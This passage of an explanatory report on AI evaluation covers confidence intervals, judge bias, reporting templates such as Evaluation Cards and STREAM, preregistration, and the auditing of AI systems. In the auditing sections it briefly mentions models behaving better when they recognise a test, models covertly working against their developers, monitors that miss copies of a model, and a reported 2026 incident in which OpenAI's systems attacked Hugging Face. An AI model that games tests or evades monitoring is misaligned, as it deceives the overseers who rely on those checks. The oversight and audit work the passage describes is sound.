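The GLMMs also failed to converge in several cases, and the standard significance test sometimes gave a different result from the bootstrap even when the fit seemed fine. Długosz and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on the bootstrap. Their results weaken the original claim but don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a test can easily miss a drop of several points. A decline in nearly every model is also suggestive, even if few are individually significant.

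The UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian alternative, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is software for multilevel models in which items sit within topics and topics within broader domains. It uses partial pooling, so results on one reasoning benchmark influence the estimate for another. Its developers say this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which helps when running one task can cost hundreds of dollars. The disadvantage is that pooling pulls estimates towards each other even if the benchmarks measure unrelated things. Luettgau and colleagues recommend comparing several statistical models by how well they predict the data, and checking that the fitting procedure has worked.

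A Bayesian analysis is helpful when a decision depends on a threshold, because it gives the probability that the true value exceeds that threshold. In the worked example, using a prior that favors no particular accuracy, the probability that the model meets the employer's 75% requirement is about 96% if the items are independent and about 85% if they come in the 40 groups. An employer can more easily decide whether an 85% probability is good enough than interpret an interval from 70.4% to 89.6%.

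Most evaluators could reasonably report the simple average with a standard error corrected for groups, and add a GLMM when they have results for many models. If the two methods give noticeably different accuracies, they should find out why before publishing either.

### Errors that more items do not reduce

Some errors stay the same however many items a test has. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging within one test design reduces variation from items, prompt rewordings and repeated runs, but not the effects of temperature, the choice of model or the scoring method. It recommends varying these choices and reporting how much the result changes.

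If an LLM judge favours one system over another, testing on more items will only measure that preference more precisely. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), only adding judges reduces this part of the error. Testing on more items also doesn't correct a judge's constant bias in a single score. If the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, it will still be 6 points too high on 20,000 answers, even though the confidence interval will extend less than a point either side.

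With agents, the scaffold around the model is a further source of error for anyone who wants to rank the underlying models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a mixed model that included terms for models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. They express the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/tasks + V(model × scaffold)/scaffolds + V(rest)/(tasks × scaffolds))

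V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(model × task) is the variance due to some models doing better on particular tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is the variance due to some models working better with particular scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except V(model × scaffold), which is divided only by the number of scaffolds. If V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

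Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark rankings of complete systems had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. These values are uncertain because the nine benchmarks in their main dataset used only two or three scaffolds each. A company that will use one particular scaffold can ignore this source of error.

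A confidence interval also can't show whether the employer chose a good measure, which is a question of construct validity. If the answer key for the 200 items comes from the firm's past recruiters, expanding the test to 20,000 items would shrink the margin from 5.5 points to about half a point, but the score would still measure agreement with those recruiters, including their mistakes.

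## Reporting an evaluation

People read an evaluation report to decide what the result means for their own use of a system or to repeat the test, and they need more than a score to do either.

### Adding the details to a bare claim

Suppose a vendor states on its website that "model X scores 80% on benchmark Y". Each of the benchmark's 200 items pairs a CV with a job advertisement, and the model has to judge whether the applicant meets the job's requirements.

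The reader first needs to know how the vendor calculated the 80%. The figure probably means that the model got 160 items right with one attempt at each. But some programming benchmarks count a task as solved if any of five attempts works, and under that rule a model with a 28% chance of success on each attempt would score about 81%.

The reader also needs something to compare the score with. If 160 of the 200 applicants fall short of the requirements, a program that always answers "no" also scores 80%. If half of them fall short, that program scores only 50%, and the model's 80% is much more impressive. An experienced recruiter's score on the same items would be more useful still.

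A vendor reporting an evaluation has to name the exact version of the model. *Evaluation Cards* lists two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The vendor should also state which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

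Settings can also change the score. If the vendor's length limit cut off 20 answers before the model reached a conclusion, the model got 160 of its 180 finished answers right, or 89%. A buyer who sets a higher limit could well see better results. The harness, the program that runs a benchmark and grades the answers, can affect the score too. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points, and Hugging Face researchers traced one such difference to different harnesses.

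Evaluators sometimes change a benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned a biology benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed the change would wrongly compare o3's score with scores on the original.

With its uncertainty, its evaluator and the other tests they ran included, the vendor's claim might read:

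> In March, the vendor tested version 2.1 of model X once on each of the 200 items in benchmark Y. It used the published prompt, no tools, safeguards on, temperature 0 and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The model got 160 items right (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 90%). The interval is wide because the items come from only 40 advertisements. Answering "no" every time would score 55%, and two experienced recruiters averaged 88%. The vendor also ran two other benchmarks and reports both below.

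A buyer can now see that the model does much better than a trivial strategy but perhaps worse than the buyer's own recruiters. Another evaluator with the same items could repeat the test.

### The Canadian institute's advice

Canada's AI safety institute asks for much the same information in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network). At a minimum, the institute wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

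The institute says the intended use matters because a test that asks each harmful question once may be adequate for typical users, but a malicious user may rephrase the same question hundreds of times. The institute also asks for the date and origin of the data, because the answers to some questions, such as who is Canada's prime minister, change over time. If software or an LLM judge did the scoring, the report should state to what extent people checked the scores.

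The post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. But if both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison could still show a real difference. Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes the results for each question, which the post does not ask for.

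### Templates and checklists

Templates turn this kind of advice into fields to fill in. They started with datasheets and model cards, which describe data and models more than tests. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model card includes performance figures but no structured record of how the developer obtained them.

Some later checklists are for fields that use machine learning as a tool. REFORMS, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024), gives consensus recommendations for scientific studies based on machine learning. TRIPOD+AI, by Gary Collins and colleagues (2024), covers clinical prediction models that use either machine learning or ordinary regression, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack.

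STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports that AI companies publish with new models. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Besides the method and scores, a report that follows STREAM states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation. These additional details are useful because a company can run a sound test and still give its staff too little time to act on the results.

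Two other templates document information beyond the score. Audit Cards (McCaslin and colleagues) record the context of an evaluation, including limits on computing and data access and any independent review. BenchmarkCards (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) standardise descriptions of benchmarks to help people choose one.

| Template | What it documents | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | How someone collected a dataset and what it suits | People choosing data |
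| Model cards | A model's intended uses and performance | People choosing or overseeing a model |
| REFORMS | A scientific study that uses machine learning | Researchers and reviewers |
| TRIPOD+AI | A clinical prediction model | Medical researchers and journals |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a model report | AI companies and their outside critics |
| Audit Cards | The resources, access and review behind an evaluation | People deciding how far to trust it |
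| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark's aims and methods | People choosing a benchmark |
| Eval Factsheets | How an evaluation works and how reliable it is | Evaluators and researchers |
| Evaluation Cards | Individual published scores and their context | Researchers and policymakers |

An Eval Factsheet is a form with 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, in five groups: who made the evaluation, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. Bordes and colleagues at Meta, who designed the form, filled in three as examples. Their card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, usefully records that its GPT-4 judge agreed with people 80% of the time and favours certain styles. But the card also describes the test as a continuous arena with regular updates, which is true of a sister project, Chatbot Arena, while MT-Bench is listed on the same card as a set of just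 80 questions. If the form's designers can make this kind of mistake, hurried developers will too, so a completed form still needs checking.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST zero draft, covers datasets and models but not whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for systems less mature. For the hiring tool, the draft would cover the model but not the text extractor or the screen that recruiters see.

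### How Evaluation Cards works

Most of these templates cover one part of the subject and need someone to fill them in. In June 2026, the EvalEval Coalition described Evaluation Cards, a tool that instead combines information already available. It uses benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and code repositories, records of test runs from a shared database called Every Eval Ever, and public catalogues of models. It covers only language models.

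The software first splits each record into single results. For example, a record of GPT-4o's scores from the HELM test suite contains five benchmark scores and their average. The software splits this record into six results and labels the average as a summary, so that it isn't counted as a sixth benchmark in rankings. It then matches different names for the same model, benchmark or metric.

#### The path from family to metric

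Each score gets a path through five levels, though not every benchmark uses the second:

1. Family: a group of related benchmarks.
2. Composite: a published collection that includes the benchmark.
3. Benchmark: the test itself.
4. Split: a part of the test, such as algebra.
5. Metric: the scoring rule.

*Evaluation Cards* gives an example in which the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH is expanded into the path MATH > Artificial Analysis > MATH-500 > advanced maths > accuracy. The path lets a reader see that the score refers to one part of one version of MATH, and that a lower score on another part would not contradict it.

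#### The four signals

The reproducibility signal is a warning that appears if a record lacks any of the fields the tool treats as the minimum for rerunning a test. These fields are the temperature and the maximum answer length. If the model acts as an agent, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits. Nearly all the public results collected so far trigger the warning. Even a result without it may be impossible to repeat, because the minimum for ordinary tests does not include the prompt. On its website, the EvalEval Coalition asks developers to report more, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the number of attempts.

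The completeness signal measures how much of a benchmark's documentation exists:

completeness = (sum of the scores for 28 fields)/28

A field scores 1 if someone has filled it in and 0 if not, and a field with several parts can get a fraction. With 20 full fields, one half-full field and seven empty ones, a benchmark scores 20.5/28, or 73%. All fields count equally, so a missing scoring rubric lowers the score as much as a missing note on whether anyone still maintains the benchmark.

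The provenance signal shows whether the developer, an independent party or both together produced a score, and whether anyone else has reported one for the same path. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark. The tool does not verify the evaluator's description of its relationship with the developer.

The comparability signal is a warning that appears when scores for the same model and path are too far apart:

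(highest score − lowest score)/(range of the scale) > 0.05

The tool applies this test to one party's results under different settings and to different parties' results. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, LLM Stats reports 84.7% and Artificial Analysis reports 98.9%. These scores differ by 0.142 of the scale, so the tool shows the warning and any recorded differences in set-up.

A fixed 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. On a 30-question exam, two questions are worth 6.7 points, so ordinary variation between runs can trigger the warning. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a 3-point gap is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't trigger the warning. The published formula also defines parties by their relationship to the developer, so two independent laboratories would count as one party, although the paper's examples treat them separately.

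Name matching is another source of error. In a check of 200 names of each type, the software matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Scores may appear to conflict if the software treats two different benchmarks as the same one, and it may miss a real conflict if it splits one benchmark in two.

#### The two reader modes

Researchers and policymakers see the same records in different forms. Summary mode, the default, explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. If the prompting details are missing, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Research mode lists the exact missing fields, the scoring configuration and the settings that differ between conflicting results.

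Neither mode fills gaps with estimates or gives a pass or fail grade. The designers want to make omissions visible without implying that a well-documented test is a good one. A benchmark with a contaminated test set and a wrong answer key could score 100% for completeness, and the designers acknowledge that developers may still advertise a high score as if it showed quality.

### Preregistration

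A report written after testing can describe some tests completely and omit the others. If a vendor compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one on which its own model leads by a statistically significant margin at the usual 5% level. If it publishes only that result, readers cannot detect the omission, even from a perfectly completed reporting template.

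Preregistration means recording a study's plan before seeing the results. Researchers usually upload their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a repository that timestamps the file, so readers can later compare the plan with the report. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice after researchers withheld unfavourable findings or tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

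Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt preregistration to AI. Their protocol has six phases:

1. State the purpose, the technical objectives and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register everything decided so far.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and investigate anything unexpected.
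6. Draw conclusions, explain any changes to the plan and register the final report.

For the hiring tool, the employer might register a plan to use last year's 1,000 applications, require a recall of at least 70%, and compare the tool with a second recruiter. During the pilot, the employer may discover that the tool can't open scanned CVs. It can exclude them, but it has to report the change and should give the result both with and without them. If the employer dropped the scanned CVs without comment after seeing that the tool did badly on them, the reported recall would be higher than the actual recall.

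The protocol allows an evaluator to register a plan privately, for instance with a review board. This helps when the plan contains sensitive material, but an evaluator with several private plans could show outsiders only the most flattering one. Registration also cannot prove that nobody ran the test beforehand. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages testing beforehand because feedback may force changes to the plan, but this works only if someone gives feedback.

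*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, shows what a registered plan can include. Its plan covered which papers to include, how to handle missing values and how to validate the coding, and the paper has a section on deviations from the plan. However, the paper says only that the plan was time-stamped before the paper appeared online. Readers worried about selective analysis need to know whether it was time-stamped before the researchers saw the data.

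Classical machine learning needs a looser form of pre-registration. Researchers who build a predictive model often try many variables and types of model, and *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* argues that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Its two-part protocol starts with questions that researchers answer before training a model or looking at correlations in the data. The paper also cautions that pre-registration doesn't guarantee construct validity. For example, an employer could register a plan to measure a hiring model's agreement with biased recruiters, and follow that plan exactly.

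There is little direct evidence that PREP-Eval improves AI evaluations. The PREP-Eval paper illustrates the protocol with six cases, but five are existing studies fitted to it afterwards and one is hypothetical. The argument for using it is based on experience in other fields and on the small effort of writing down a plan that a careful evaluator needs anyway.

### How much to disclose

The case for publishing everything about an evaluation rests on four premises:

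1. A score can guide a decision only if the reader can tell whether it applies to their case.
2. This depends on details such as the items, prompts and settings, which the evaluator has and the reader lacks.
3. Evaluators can't predict which details each reader will need.
4. Developers who test their own models benefit from omitting unfavourable details, so readers can't assume that the missing ones are harmless.

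The worked claim about model X supports the first two. The third is plausible because a hospital, a rival laboratory and a regulator will ask different questions about the same score. For the fourth, Carro and colleagues note that in recent reports developers give little reason beyond popularity for choosing their benchmarks, and do not make clear whether they ran others.

A reader needs either the details of an evaluation or a good reason to trust someone who has checked them, so it does not quite follow from the premises that evaluators should publish everything. The objections to full disclosure are strongest where readers have good reason to trust a checker.

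One objection to publishing items is that it leads to contamination. The AAIMES Network post proposes withholding some items as a control. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 1,000 items, publishes 200 and keeps 800 private. If a new model scores 90% on the public items and 78% on the private ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and contamination is the likely explanation. The private score is the better guide to the model's ability. The post suggests that evaluators may have to withhold a large share, because developers can use published items to generate similar training examples, but it describes the right amount as an open question.

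Another objection is that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this, but add that good records can also speed up later work. AI companies often write their reports under heavy commercial pressure, and a small team may have nobody to spare for a 27-question form.

Automatic extraction answers part of this objection. Every Eval Ever converts results from three widely used harnesses into a common format and accepts records with blank fields. Shared records can also save money. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the database's results would cost up to $370,000, without counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. But software can only extract what the evaluator recorded, such as a temperature setting in a log. People still have to explain why the evaluator chose the benchmark and which results they left out.

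The most serious objection to full reporting is that some findings are hazardous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may need questions and answers that would themselves help, and a full account of a successful jailbreak would let readers repeat it. The AAIMES Network post recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets an explanation of how the evaluator built and validated the test, perhaps with invented examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

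These objections justify withholding test items and attack methods, but very little else. Publishing the temperature, the number of items, the confidence interval or the name of the evaluator takes a few minutes and would not contaminate a test or help someone build a weapon. A company that omits these details on safety grounds should have to explain how publishing them would be unsafe.

For details that really are hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the published report. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer alone, but the statement's value depends on the third party's access and independence. The statement should specify what the third party saw, what it checked and whether the developer could edit its conclusions.

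## Auditing: criteria, access and independence

An audit of the hiring tool would start with the same tests as an evaluation. The auditor also has to decide what to compare the results with, check that the evidence is sound, and give an opinion that an applicant, a buyer or a regulator can rely on.

The criteria need to be set before anyone sees the results. The hiring tool failed the four-fifths rule because it shortlisted 12% of the men and 7% of the women. An auditor who chose the criterion afterwards could instead require a gap of less than 10 percentage points, and the tool would pass with its gap of 5 points.

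An auditor also needs evidence about the organisation. If the vendor replaced the model in June and the employer's records come from May, an auditor who only analysed the records would be assessing a model that is no longer in use. To learn about the replacement, the auditor would have to read the vendor's change log or ask an engineer.

Ordinary quality checks can miss harms that a system causes while working as intended. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) compares such a system to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes a river. Engineers who check only for reliability will approve the plant. The paper also argues that auditors should follow an established procedure, because audits depend on human judgement and a company that dislikes the result can dismiss it as opinion. International surveys of tax compliance suggest that companies are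 more willing to accept an audit's results if the auditors used a fixed and vetted method.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit procedure for a company's own staff to use before a product's launch. They kept it internal because outside auditors usually examine a product after it has affected people, and can often see only its outputs, since companies protect training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

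| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the intended use and compare it with the company's principles | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built the system, interview them, and list possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview records, failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records that developers should have kept | Audit checklist, datasheets, model cards |
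| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what has to change | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool follows this procedure. During scoping, the auditors read the product plan, which describes a tool for office jobs, and consider whom it could disadvantage, such as people with career gaps. They may also learn that a client wants to use the tool for warehouse jobs, which it was not designed for.

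In the mapping stage, auditors interview the people who built each part of the system and carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace. They write down how each component could fail, why, and what would follow. For example, they might note that the text extractor scrambles two-column CVs because it reads straight across the page, so qualified people rank too low.

Next, the auditors use a checklist to collect the documents. If the vendor has no datasheet for its training data, the auditors record that as a finding, even if the model does well on every test, because nobody can tell whose past applications the model learned from.

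During testing, the auditors submit two-column CVs and pairs of applications that differ only in the name. They rank the risks by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. The extractor fault affects many people and can cost them an interview, so it should rank near the top.

In the reflection stage, the auditors and the product team agree on a plan for fixing the faults. They collect all the documents in a design history file, modelled on the record of every stage of development that US law requires medical device makers to keep. Managers can then launch, delay or abandon the tool.

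Raji and colleagues describe an internal audit as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider the slowness useful in an industry that releases products quickly. The procedure's main weakness is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing and report mainly to its managers. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes objectivity difficult. They illustrate the audit's stages with an invented company, so their paper doesn't show whether a real one would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice. An internal audit does leave records that outside auditors can use later, and without those records an outside audit may have little to examine.

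### An audit procedure tried at two organisations

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure meant to work for both internal and external audits, at any point in a system's life. It adapts a procedure from ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, and has phases for planning, fieldwork and reporting. Benbouzid and colleagues also doubted that a company would discover whether its system was ethical by auditing itself against principles it chose itself.

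In the planning phase, auditors map the system onto a standard life cycle with four parts: defining the task, managing the data, managing the model, and deploying it. They select the steps that matter and decide which records to request for each. They identify risks using questions from the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. An audit of a vendor that buys its model ready-made might concentrate on task definition and deployment.

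In the fieldwork phase, auditors collect what the developers disclose, such as a model card, and what they can find themselves by querying the model or searching its database. Disclosed information is only as accurate as the people who wrote it. If a vendor states in a model card that the training data covers 30 occupations, for example, an auditor with access to the database can check by counting them.

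The auditors then run compliance tests, which look for differences between what the developers specified and what they built. These tests can't reveal a bad specification. Benbouzid and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, as evidence that meeting a specification may not be enough if the developers chose an unsuitable measure of performance. Auditors who suspect this can design their own tests, although this makes audits harder to compare. They can also ask the developers to write out their argument that the system is good enough to use, and then challenge the argument's assumptions one at a time.

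In the reporting phase, the auditors also decide what should trigger the next audit. The trigger could be a date, or an event such as a client using the tool in a new country.

The researchers piloted the procedure on real systems at two organisations, both members of the etami consortium. Pilots like these can show that auditors are able to carry out the steps, and these two also revealed some possible improvements. But both organisations had volunteered, so the pilots are a weak test of how the procedure would work at a company that has something to hide. An auditor who relies on documents disclosed by such a company would be especially easy to mislead.

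### What auditors need to see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine or work with the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on an input. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), added the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything around the model: code, training data, documentation, and the developer's own test results. Interviews with staff also provide this kind of information.

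Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rigorous audit has to support conclusions about inputs that the auditors didn't try.
2. Black-box auditors learn only from the inputs they try, which are a tiny fraction of what users will enter.
3. Outputs can mislead. A model's explanation of an answer may not be the real reason for it, and a model that seems harmless may be producing harmful answers that a filter removes.
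4. With the weights, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently, study each component separately, and retrain the model slightly to see what abilities it has hidden.
5. With the documents and data, they can aim their tests at likely faults and check how the developer worked.
6. Black-box access alone is therefore not enough for a rigorous audit.

The second premise is easy to illustrate. If a system fails badly on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. The fourth premise depends more on the state of research. Auditors can retrain a model and observe the effects, but they can't yet read most of what its weights encode, so white-box access doesn't let them fully explain its behaviour.

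The conclusion holds for an auditor who wants to state that a system is free of some fault. It is weaker for one who wants to show that a fault exists, because a single reproducible failure is enough. Raji and colleagues cite an external audit of facial analysis software that needed only the software's outputs to find much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Likewise, anyone who can send the hiring tool 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name can measure how much the name affects the tool's output.

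Companies object that deeper access is a security risk, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work with the weights without being able to copy them. A company could let auditors submit programs that it runs on its own computers, or have them work on its premises with its equipment. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since an attacker could bribe or deceive each additional person with access.

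Companies already show trade secrets to outsiders under contract, which weakens the objection that their training data and methods are too valuable to competitors to show auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list financial auditors, potential buyers of the company, and security testers as examples of such outsiders. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. These measures protect the company, but readers of the audit can't check the evidence themselves and must rely more on the auditor's reputation.

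For developers of the most capable models, the timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that this is too late because the company may have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which testing the model cannot reveal. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo, a non-profit that tests models for deception, cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

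An auditor can get some of this wider access without working inside the company. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this non-public evidence so that readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

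### Who audits the auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. To find out who was doing so, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini compiled a catalogue for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) of 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. They surveyed the group anonymously, received 152 responses, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

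One survey study found no widely used standards for audits, so a company's statement that its product had been audited meant very little by itself. Almost none of the respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The study also classified auditors by their relationship to the company. A first-party auditor is an employee, a second-party auditor is a contractor, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the company. A consultancy that the vendor hires is therefore not a third party. Third-party auditors have the most freedom to publish, but they usually have the least access.

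The researchers made six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to have independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Make companies disclose the main findings of audits so that other experts can review them.
4. Consider real-world harm, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
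5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them.

Many of those surveyed earn their living from audits, so they have a financial interest in supporting compulsory audits. Proposals to tell people about automated decisions and to consult those at risk are less open to this objection, because they would create little extra work for auditors. They would also improve the audit of the hiring tool. A rejected applicant who knows that software ranked the applications can report that it misread a CV, which an auditor would otherwise be unlikely to find out about.

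The survey describes the field as it was in 2022, before most of the work on large language models, and the 152 people who answered may differ from those who didn't. But the basic conflict of interest hasn't changed. A company can choose and pay its auditor, then hire a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that contracts follow standard terms, which would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. The money could come from a fund to which all developers contribute.

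### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if someone steals it or if the company's staff use it carelessly. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

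At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. If a developer states that it monitors everything its model does inside the company, an auditor at this level might review the developer's description of the monitor and test the monitor on some examples. The auditor could conclude at most that the monitor works on those examples, provided the description is accurate. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

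At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements, and assess risks across the company. They might interview the engineers and check deployment records for copies of the model that the monitor doesn't cover. Assuming nobody falsified the records, they could then say whether the company's monitoring is adequate as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

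At AAL-3, auditors would make still fewer assumptions, so they might need their own way of confirming that the records are complete. At AAL-4, they could rule out any materially significant deception by the company, including, in the example, a hidden data centre running unmonitored copies. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and pilots to make them possible.

The levels are useful because they separate the quality of the auditors' work from how strong their conclusions can be. Careful auditors with little access can still provide only weak assurance. But a single number can hide differences in access across areas. Auditors might have excellent access to a model's training and none to the company's security arrangements, so readers would need to know the audit's scope as well as its level.

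Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if any assumption no longer holds. Periodic reviews are enough for parts of a company that change slowly, such as its safety culture, while software could check the model's settings continuously.

The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it, so there is reason to examine the recommendations with some care. However, the paper also proposes an official body to oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation, which would restrict the authors' own organisations.

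### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

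Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

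OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of several assignments.

| Assessor | What they examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, including internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
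| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Model internals |

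(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and a checkpoint is a saved copy from partway through training.)

#### Access and scope

All of these arrangements go beyond black-box testing, but they differ mainly in who decides what the assessors see next. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit Transluce, describes a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Transluce's staff can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

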